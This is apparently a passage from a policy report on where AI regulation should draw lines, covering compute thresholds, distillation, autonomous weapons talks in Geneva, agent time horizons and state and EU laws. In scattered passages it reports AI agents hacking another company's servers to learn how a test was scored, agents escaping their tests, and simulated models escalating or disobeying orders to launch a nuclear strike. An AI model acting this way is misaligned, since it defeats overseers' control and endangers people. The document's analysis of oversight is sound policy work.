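Training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for a 1,000-token answer. If the model reasons through a million tokens first, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The longer attempt may succeed where the short one fails, as OpenAI found when it gave GPT-5.6 more time on hacking problems, but the model's training compute is the same either way. An army with many chips could therefore get more out of a model than most of the public can.

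This is a serious gap in a treaty that stops new training but lets existing models run. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that using existing models did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer, and that controlling use would require more invasive measures than controlling training. The first judgment looks out of date now that METR believes AI's help with research has probably sped up progress at Anthropic.

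### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a more capable "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) calls distillation a major reason why the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one popular leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Keeping the teacher's files secret does not prevent distillation, because the developer needs only the teacher's answers.

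Elbaum's main example makes distillation look cheaper than it is. In 2023 Stanford researchers produced a student model for $600, which he compares with a training cost of $82,000 for Meta's Llama. But the student was a copy of Llama that the researchers had trained further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of Meta's spending.

Even so, distillation can reduce training compute enough to keep a model below a threshold. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the EU's lowest threshold. Regulators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but a developer who had copied a rival's answers without permission would be unlikely to disclose the copying.

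Distillation suits armed forces because a drone cannot carry the hardware that a large model needs. A contractor could distil a large commercial model into one small enough to run on a drone, and a scale rule would cover only the large model. Elbaum also wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before public release. That might slow foreign copying, but it would put the newest models into military use before outsiders could find their faults.

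### Narrow biological models

Scientists use some models trained on gene or protein sequences, instead of ordinary text, to design new molecules. Training one with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would take 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even MIRI's monitoring threshold.

President Biden's 2023 order tried to deal with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would not have covered the example either. Scher and colleagues would encourage specialised work such as drug discovery, because their agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than epidemics.

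Small scientific models can be dangerous. Gupta and Reddie cite research showing that people can readily repurpose AI built for drug discovery to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on official watch lists. Making the compounds would still take materials and skill. But a threshold that excludes these models gives no warning of one route to catastrophe.

### The "LLM mirage"

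Gupta and Reddie criticize compute thresholds more broadly. They call the belief that security risks grow in proportion to the computing power used to train large language models (LLMs) the "LLM mirage". In their view, the AI most likely to change a war is small and cheap. If a simple model helps a drone worth thousands of dollars destroy equipment worth millions, the side losing the equipment cannot afford the exchange for long. They give the example of Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

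Computing controls can also fail for the most advanced models. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules.

They are right about weapons. The tank-recognition model is more than a million times below the EU's higher threshold, and any practical adjustment that covered it would also cover an enormous amount of harmless software. But they do not address misalignment. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to learn how a test was scored, and a model that can only find radar dishes will not do that.

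Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds but have regulators set them from tests of what particular combinations of data, algorithms and chips can do, and update them when the results change. Scholefield and colleagues use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need a full audit. Compute works better in this role than as the sole measure of danger, though the filter still misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

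### Regulating large developers instead

Another way to use scale is to regulate large developers rather than large models, as the revenue tests in California and New York suggest. A developer would stay covered if it found a better algorithm, distilled a model or let a model reason for longer, because none of these changes the company's size. Rules for developers can also cover practices that aren't specific to one model, such as protecting against theft and supervising internal tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was any question of selling a product.

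Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a frontier model while its revenue stayed under $500 million, and a defence ministry's revenue would always be under that threshold.

A test based on the number of advanced chips an organisation controls would close both gaps. A threshold of 10,000 chips would cover a ministry with 20,000, whether it used them for one frontier model or hundreds of small ones. It would also cover a weather service that had more than 10,000 chips but never trained a general-purpose model, so regulators would need a quick way to exempt it.

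## Drawing the line at autonomy

The number of chips a developer owns does not measure how much it lets its models do alone. A rule based on autonomy addresses that directly, and it could apply to both companies and armies, since either can let machines act on their own. But "autonomy" has two meanings, and a rule written for one can miss most of what the other covers.

In weapons, autonomy concerns whether a person or the machine makes particular decisions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In AI agents, autonomy means how long and how freely the software works unsupervised, whatever the job.

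A system can have one kind of autonomy and almost none of the other. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s, uses simple tracking software to find and attack radar transmitters by itself, but it can do nothing else. A coding agent may work all night on a company's servers with no connection to any weapon.

### Three disputes about autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017, and from 2024 it tried to agree on the elements of a possible set of rules. Bruun and colleagues describe three disputes that took up much of the group's time in 2025.

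One disagreement was about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. They feared a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, suggested keeping the word but explaining it. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, a system can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon if it "can be used in a way that does not result in loss of life".

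States also disagreed about whether a weapon must perform all three functions. India, Japan and Singapore thought it must, and warned that without the word "identify" the talks would spread to guided missiles, which home in on a target that a person has already chosen. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the rules. The December draft required all three functions, but even that may not exclude missiles. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, critics of a similar American definition say that it could include heat-seeking missiles and naval mines.

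The third dispute was over the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced it to bring together states that wanted "meaningful human control" over every such weapon and states that thought the human role should depend on the situation. Most states endorsed the phrase but disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the law of war already implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance on how to obey the law, but not a legal requirement. If Austria is right, a state that uses an autonomous weapon without this control is already breaking the law, regardless of the outcome of the Geneva talks.

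### What governments agreed in 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. Delegates had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September.

Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. On his reading, a drone that can choose and attack targets by itself meets the definition even if its crew usually approves each shot.

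He also distinguished a group of targets from a category. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they set the weapon to attack "tanks" and it selects which ones, the weapon is autonomous. American policy makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include some "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch.

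Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening other parts of the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. For frontier AI, these cuts matter more than the argument over "lethal". When a weapon contains a commercial model, its unpredictability may come from training, and under a text that deals mainly with use, the commander answers for a fault the developer introduced. Weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements for testing and predictability essential.

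American domestic policy is broader than the Geneva text. The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) reproduces with comments, covers design and development as well as use, and it includes non-lethal force and semi-autonomous weapons. At least on paper, the United States therefore requires more of its own armed forces than it accepted in the Geneva text.

On 21 November the treaty's members responded to the report by giving the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on these weapons. They will decide whether it is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the treaty works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate for a binding treaty.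 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some support, because the parties had been far apart. Two months earlier, Russia's delegate had seen no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Both countries can still block the result in 2028.

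The content of the rules is also unsettled. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, such as attacks on surrendering soldiers. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus, by contrast, may carry troops in the morning and civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The draft report that the ICRC commented on in August included neither rule.

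States that want a binding treaty could leave the consensus system so that no single state could veto the text. Bruun and colleagues point out that these states could go to the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

### Weapons that are nearly autonomous

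Suppose a program finds a target, chooses a missile and aims it, but cannot fire until a soldier presses a key. The weapon falls outside the Geneva definition because a person still takes part in engaging the target. An engineer could make it autonomous by removing the key-press step from the software.

In den Bosch's reading helps when the weapon already has both modes, because the weapon's capability counts rather than the setting its crew has chosen. It is less clear whether the reading covers a weapon that would first need a software update. An army could keep thousands of drones one update short of autonomy and install that update on the first day of a war. An inspector who examined the drones beforehand would find nothing that the definition covers.

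*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* argues that thresholds such as "full autonomy" exclude most of the systems that armed forces now use or will soon have. One influential definition covers only weapons that learn to exceed human expectations without any human intervention. The paper proposes extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

1. It needs modern machine learning to work, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places.
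2. The machine learning helps to make decisions about lethal force, or gives advice on them, with some degree of autonomy and "with or without human oversight".

The second criterion brings in decision-support software, including the Maven system that American forces used in Iran. Seven of the paper's 26 example systems are for command and planning, including Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of Meta's language model. The Harpy would not qualify, because its simple software behaves predictably.

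This definition is only partly based on behaviour, although the paper describes it that way. The first criterion depends on the technology inside a system and the second on its role. If two missiles make the same mistake, only the one with a neural network gets extra scrutiny. "Advice" is also broad. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports may influence a strike, but to establish that, an inspector would have to find out how officers use the summaries, which is as difficult as applying a purpose test.

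That breadth is tolerable in a rule that requires testing, because including a harmless system leads only to an unnecessary test, but it would be a serious fault in a ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites an earlier proposal to agree on several levels of autonomy. Duties could then increase gradually, but governments, which have struggled to agree on one boundary, would have to agree on several.

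### How long an agent can work alone

For AI agents, the best-known measure comes from METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks several times without help.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

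A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and b equal to 1, a model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

In March 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a year after Sonnet, was about 14.5 hours. That is just over four doublings, when the earlier trend predicted fewer than two. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the test tasks. But even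 the low end of that interval would mean nearly three doublings. Progress has probably stayed fast since then, judging by METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

The hours in these figures are human working hours. An agent with a 14-hour horizon might finish a 14-hour task in 30 minutes, or run for three days and fail. The tasks also have clear goals and scores, unlike much real work. Above all, a time horizon measures what a model can do alone, while the danger also depends on what its owner allows it to do. For example, a bank may stop a very capable agent after every step, while an army may leave a much weaker one running for a week.

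### Autonomy as a threshold in policy

Few policies draw the line at a specific number of hours. Anthropic came close in 2024, when its safety policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A checkpoint set in hours soon becomes outdated. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, they would go from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in about 16 months.

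Developers have since moved towards thresholds based on what autonomy might lead to. OpenAI's first safety framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk in its own right. The 2025 version instead has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, as does Anthropic's framework, and lists long-range autonomy as an area for further study. This change makes sense, because an agent that can spend a week tidying a database is autonomous but not especially dangerous.

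Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists a model's "level of autonomy" among the criteria officials may consider when deciding whether to designate it for the extra duties on catastrophic risk, but the Act doesn't set a threshold. In the United States, the Pentagon's directive applies to autonomy in weapons. The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures hacking ability, which is related to an agent's autonomy but distinct from it.

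### Controls for weapons and agents

The two kinds of autonomy differ, but some controls suit both. The December 2025 Geneva draft listed measures for keeping autonomous weapons under human control, and most have a close equivalent for software agents.

| Measure in the draft for weapons | Equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks | Limit the tasks, the running time, the networks and the number of actions |
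| Stop the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | Stop the agent from changing its own instructions or permissions |
| Make sure that people can deactivate it in time | Keep an off switch that the agent cannot reach |
| Keep it under a responsible chain of command | Name the person who authorised the work and answers for it |

These measures would have applied to the agents that escaped their tests in July 2026, and would apply equally to an agent on a defence network. Covering both civilian and military systems is the main advantage of drawing the line at autonomy when the risk is misalignment, because a misaligned system can do more damage the longer it acts without anyone checking it.

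The Pentagon's directive, the main American policy on military autonomy, does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It therefore excludes military hacking agents, the closest counterpart to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Geneva draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components", which leaves room to dispute whether hacking software is a weapon.

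The Geneva rules also keep part of the civil-military line, because they rely on the law of war, which applies only in armed conflict. A police drone that selected and shot people by itself would fit the technical definition, but the rules would not apply to that use. The ICRC warns that weapons of this kind may spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. At separate UN consultations in New York in 2025, many states welcomed the chance to discuss such uses because the Geneva talks concentrate on war.

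Rules on weapons autonomy can specify who must authorise the use of force in a war, what a machine may attack and for how long, but they are a poor tool for controlling general-purpose models. Rules on agent autonomy can limit the unsupervised work such a model does, whether a company or a ministry uses it. They would add little to the control of a drone whose software does only one job, because its danger comes from the explosive it carries.

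### Dangerous advice and empty approval

Neither kind of rule would stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen has almost no autonomy, because it only answers questions and the person who asked does everything else. A more autonomous model might help more, by ordering materials or planning experiments, but a model can supply the dangerous knowledge without that autonomy.

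Military advice has the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play military and foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

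An autonomy rule would forbid connecting such a model to real missiles but allow it to advise a president, who might follow the advice. Simulations with invented countries are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, but they show why systems should be tested for a tendency to escalate even if they can only make recommendations.

Human approval can also make a system look more controlled than it is. Suppose an officer must approve each action an AI agent takes, and she spends 30 seconds on each request. In an eight-hour shift she reviews 960. If 1% of the actions are harmful and she catches only a fifth of those at that speed, about eight harmful actions go through. If she needed five minutes to judge a request properly, the same work would take ten officers. At either speed, the records would show that a human reviewed every action.

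Governments disagree on how much review is enough. Turkey put on record that the September text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles has only seconds to work. But a rule that requires only human approval gives armies and companies an incentive to get that approval with as little review as possible.

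A better rule would require measuring how well people review requests. A regulator or a military inspector could add known errors to the requests, count how many the reviewers catch, and record how long each review takes and how often reviewers refuse a request. The same test would work for an officer checking targets and an engineer checking an agent's code.

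## How each line sorts the same systems, and how lines can be combined

A rule on autonomy does not cover dangerous advice, and the other three lines also have gaps. Applying all four to the same systems shows where the gaps are.

In the table below, the civilian-only rule resembles the EU's AI Act and exempts systems that only armed forces use. The capability rule covers models that can help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The scale rule covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. The autonomy rule covers weapons that engage targets on their own and agents that work unsupervised for long periods.

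| System | Civilian-only rule | Capability rule | Scale rule | Autonomy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army logistics chatbot built on a commercial frontier model | Misses the chatbot. Acceptable if the developer tested the model before selling it | Catches the model. Right, because the army's copy has the same abilities | Catches the model. Right, because the developer can fix faults in every copy | Misses it. Right, unless it can place orders by itself |
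| Public model that can help make a pathogen | Catches it. Right, because anyone can use it | Catches it. Right, because this ability is the danger | Catches a large model but misses a small specialised one. Wrong to miss either | Misses it. Wrong, because advice alone can be enough |
| Unreleased frontier model trained under a defence contract | Misses it. Wrong, because the training is as risky as a company's own | Catches it if somebody may test it. Right | Catches it before training starts. Right | Depends on the job. It should catch long unsupervised work |
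| Small model that steers an armed drone | Misses it. Right for a frontier rule, but the drone needs rules on force | Misses it. Right, because it cannot cause mass harm alone | Misses it. Right, for the same reason | Catches it. Right, because it may choose whom to attack |
| Civilian research agent with internet access | Catches it. Right, but it would miss the same agent at a ministry | Catches it if it hacks well. Right, but ability does not show how it behaves | Catches the model. Right, but the rule ignores what the agent may do | Catches it. Right, because nobody checks each step |

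The civilian-only rule gives a defensible result in four of the five cases. Its one clear failure, a model trained under a defence contract, is serious because such a model may be as capable as any public one, and fewer outsiders will see its mistakes. The five systems were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind is.

### Combining lines with "and" or "or"

A lawmaker who combines two lines has to decide whether a model must meet both conditions or only one for the law to apply. California's main duties apply only if both the model and its developer are above a set size. That spares small companies, but each extra condition is also another way a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

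Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a biological model may not have to reduce the risk of it helping someone make a weapon, even if the model's abilities are dangerous, because the model is too specialised. ESM3, which scientists use to design proteins, is an example. Its developer would have to reduce this risk, for instance by restricting access, only if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that this classification does not seem possible, because the Act's wording is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly.

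A regulator could combine two lines with "or" and test any model that is either above a compute threshold or built for a field on a short list of sensitive ones, such as protein or virus design. This would cover smaller specialized models that the threshold misses, but it would also mean testing more harmless models.

### Common duties for developers and separate rules on force

One combined design gives every developer the same duties, based on a model's capability or scale, and gives armed forces additional rules on the use of force. A company training a model for a defence ministry would report the training run in advance and test the model for dangerous abilities and a tendency to evade control. If the ministry later used the model to choose targets, military rules would determine who could authorise a strike. Only the military rules would apply to the drone model, and the logistics chatbot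 would need few checks beyond those on its underlying model.

The If Anyone Builds It version of MIRI's draft treaty shows how to write the common duties. Article IV would require governments to report large training runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". That wording covers an army's runs, so the treaty doesn't have to define military AI to include them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would add audits of a developer's models, security and management. Auditors could examine how well a ministry protects a model from theft without knowing how the ministry plans to use the model.

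Officials would still have to decide when the rules on force start to apply. To cover programs that recommend targets, the rules should apply once a system's output can lead to an attack, which brings back some of the difficulty of judging purpose. But a mistake in that decision would affect only the military rules, because the developer would already have tested the model.

### What current laws require of a model built for defence

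Neither American state law has a general military exemption. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model above its compute threshold, whoever the customer is. A large developer must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around its overseers. Some duties therefore apply before a ministry receives anything.

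The developer must also publish a report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. On its face, that includes delivering a model to the Pentagon. The report must cover the model's intended uses, and a large developer must also include its risk assessments. A substantially modified version needs a report too, so a military version of a public model may need its own.

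The California law also weakens these duties in three ways. Developers may redact their reports to protect national security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, explain what kind of information they removed. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. And its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government."

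The contract clause could matter most for a model built under a defence contract. If the contract makes the model's existence secret, the developer can hardly publish a report about it, but the developer must still publish one if the contract has no terms on disclosure. Federal contracting officers can therefore decide, in effect, how much of California's law applies to their suppliers.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity is harder to interpret, because the law doesn't specify whether it covers a model's unauthorised actions during an authorised operation. Suppose a military hacking agent is ordered to attack one network but also attacks a hospital's, and more than 50 patients die. Under the law, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight is a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure that many people. The developer could argue that the whole operation was lawful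 federal activity, while the state could answer that the attack on the hospital wasn't, because the model exceeded its orders.

The law has another gap for contractors that adapt existing models. It covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power, so a defence contractor that buys a frontier model and trains it a little further would probably fall below the threshold, even if it removed the safeguards.

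New York's RAISE Act has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity and allows similar redactions, but the amended text in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) has no clause that lets federal contracts override it. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model trained in Texas for a base in Nevada. It also defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, which excludes a federal department that trains its own model. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

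The EU's position depends partly on whether the AI Act's military exemption covers models as well as systems. *Recital 24* of the Act, which explains the exemption, refers to AI "systems", whether a public or private body runs them. But *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that the duties for general-purpose AI apply to models. The Act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", a difference that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) emphasises. A lawyer could therefore argue that the military exemption does not cover models, and that a company supplying a general-purpose model to a European defence ministry would still owe those duties.

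That argument is reasonable on the text but may not succeed. The recital justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaty provision that leaves national security to member states, and a court might see little point in exempting a military system while regulating the model inside it. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU courts can review national security measures that impose obligations on private firms in areas of EU law, but a contract that a company signs willingly may not count as such an obligation.

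Even if the argument succeeded, it would not apply to every defence model. Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A ministry that trains a model for its own use does not do this, and neither does an American company that supplies only the Pentagon.

| Situation | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells a frontier model to the public and an army buys it | Covers the developer | Covers the developer | Covers the developer |
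| Company trains a model only for its own country's armed forces | Covers the developer unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Covers the developer if the model has a link to New York | Arguable for a European ministry |
| Defence ministry trains its own model | No practical reach | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Armed forces use the model lawfully | Excludes the risk | Excludes the risk | Exempts exclusively military systems |

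The American laws therefore cover more defence work than the label "civilian AI law" suggests. But they mainly require companies to publish plans, follow them and report failures. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could meet every duty and still build an unsafe defence model.

### Government testers with security clearance

Another combined design keeps armed forces under the capability rules but lets government testers with security clearance check their models in secret. The United States already has much of what this would need. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often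 gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none.

CAISI also works with the TRAINS Taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Experts in nuclear weapons, hacking and disease can therefore examine the same model, which few companies could arrange by themselves.

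CAISI lacks authority over military models. Its stated job is to work with industry on commercial AI systems. Military experts help to test companies' models, but nothing in CAISI's job requires the Pentagon to submit a model it has trained or modified. CAISI is better placed than the NSA to test military models because it belongs to the Commerce Department and does not use the models in military operations. It would need a legal right to test them, enough staff, and a way to delay their use when a test went badly.

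Britain has some of the same arrangements. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess risks from frontier AI. That gives AISI access to military expertise but no authority to approve the ministry's models.

Secret testing also makes it harder to judge the testers. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). If commercial results are now secret, the public is unlikely to see military ones.

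A secret test can still warn the army that uses a faulty model. But AISI published an account of its July incident, which let other developers learn from it. Testers of a classified model could achieve some of that by telling its developer about a fault and publishing only the type of failure.

### Why secret tests would not reassure a rival

In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly proposed a model for a treaty between the United States and China. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

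A treaty that constrains development could apply to an army as well as a company, because both train models in much the same way. The difficulty is trust. The game below uses invented scores to show why a military exemption could undermine restraint even if both countries prefer restraint. Each score is how much the country choosing values the outcome.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
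| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

A country that races while its rival shows restraint scores less than it would if both showed restraint, because it also faces the danger from its own unsafe models. If the rival shows restraint with probability p, the expected score is 3p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above one half.

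Suppose inspectors confirm that every Chinese company is complying, but the treaty exempts armed forces. If American officials see a 60% chance of a secret military project, p is 0.4. Racing then scores 1.4 and restraint 1.2, so they race. If records of China's chips lowered their estimate to 20%, p would be 0.8. Restraint would then score 2.4 and racing 1.8, so they would choose restraint. Chinese officials would face the same calculation about the Pentagon. A secret American test would not change their estimate, because they would never see it.

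Opponents of AI arms control, such as Dodge and Hochberg, would dispute the scores. If winning the race were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would score 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p, so no amount of verification would make restraint the better choice. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous an unsafe model is to the country that builds it, since a greater risk of misalignment strengthens the case for restraint.

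Cold War inspections gave rival states evidence that secret domestic tests cannot provide. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). AI has no comparable gate where inspectors can watch what leaves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) finds that current techniques cannot reliably prove a model's inner workings to other parties, and describes computing power as more promising to verify.

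Given these limits, governments could draw the line by scale in agreements with rivals, since foreign inspectors can check chips and training runs, and by capability tests at home, where cleared testers can see the model. Mark Daley, writing for War on the Rocks in August 2026, places frontier computing power between nuclear technology, which is fairly easy to inspect, and biotechnology, which is much harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements even under pessimistic assumptions, some with existing hardware and others after major investment.

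This division would leave each country unsure how the other's models behave. China could learn that the Pentagon had completed a large training run but not whether the resulting model evades control.

### If governments refuse duties on their armed forces

Governments may reject even these checks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions like the EU's recur across the jurisdictions it covers. Defence rules there are often unpublished, and their absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". A government could therefore say its armed forces have their own strict rules, and neither its citizens nor its rivals could verify this.

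A duty to test for faults should be easier to accept than a limit on an army's models, because the ministry would still decide how to use them. President Trump's June memorandum already requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, so a law could assign a separate body to check this.

A government could also put the duty on its suppliers, which are easier to fine than ministries. California's law does this, but one of its clauses lets the customer remove much of the duty by contract. A better clause would let a contract keep a report from the public but still require the developer to send it to a cleared official outside the defence ministry.

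Insisting that a treaty include military duties could do more harm than good if the United States or China refused to sign it as a result. Negotiators could put those duties in a separate protocol that countries could join later. A country that signed only the main treaty would still have to report its companies' training runs and account for their chips, including any it transferred to its armed forces.
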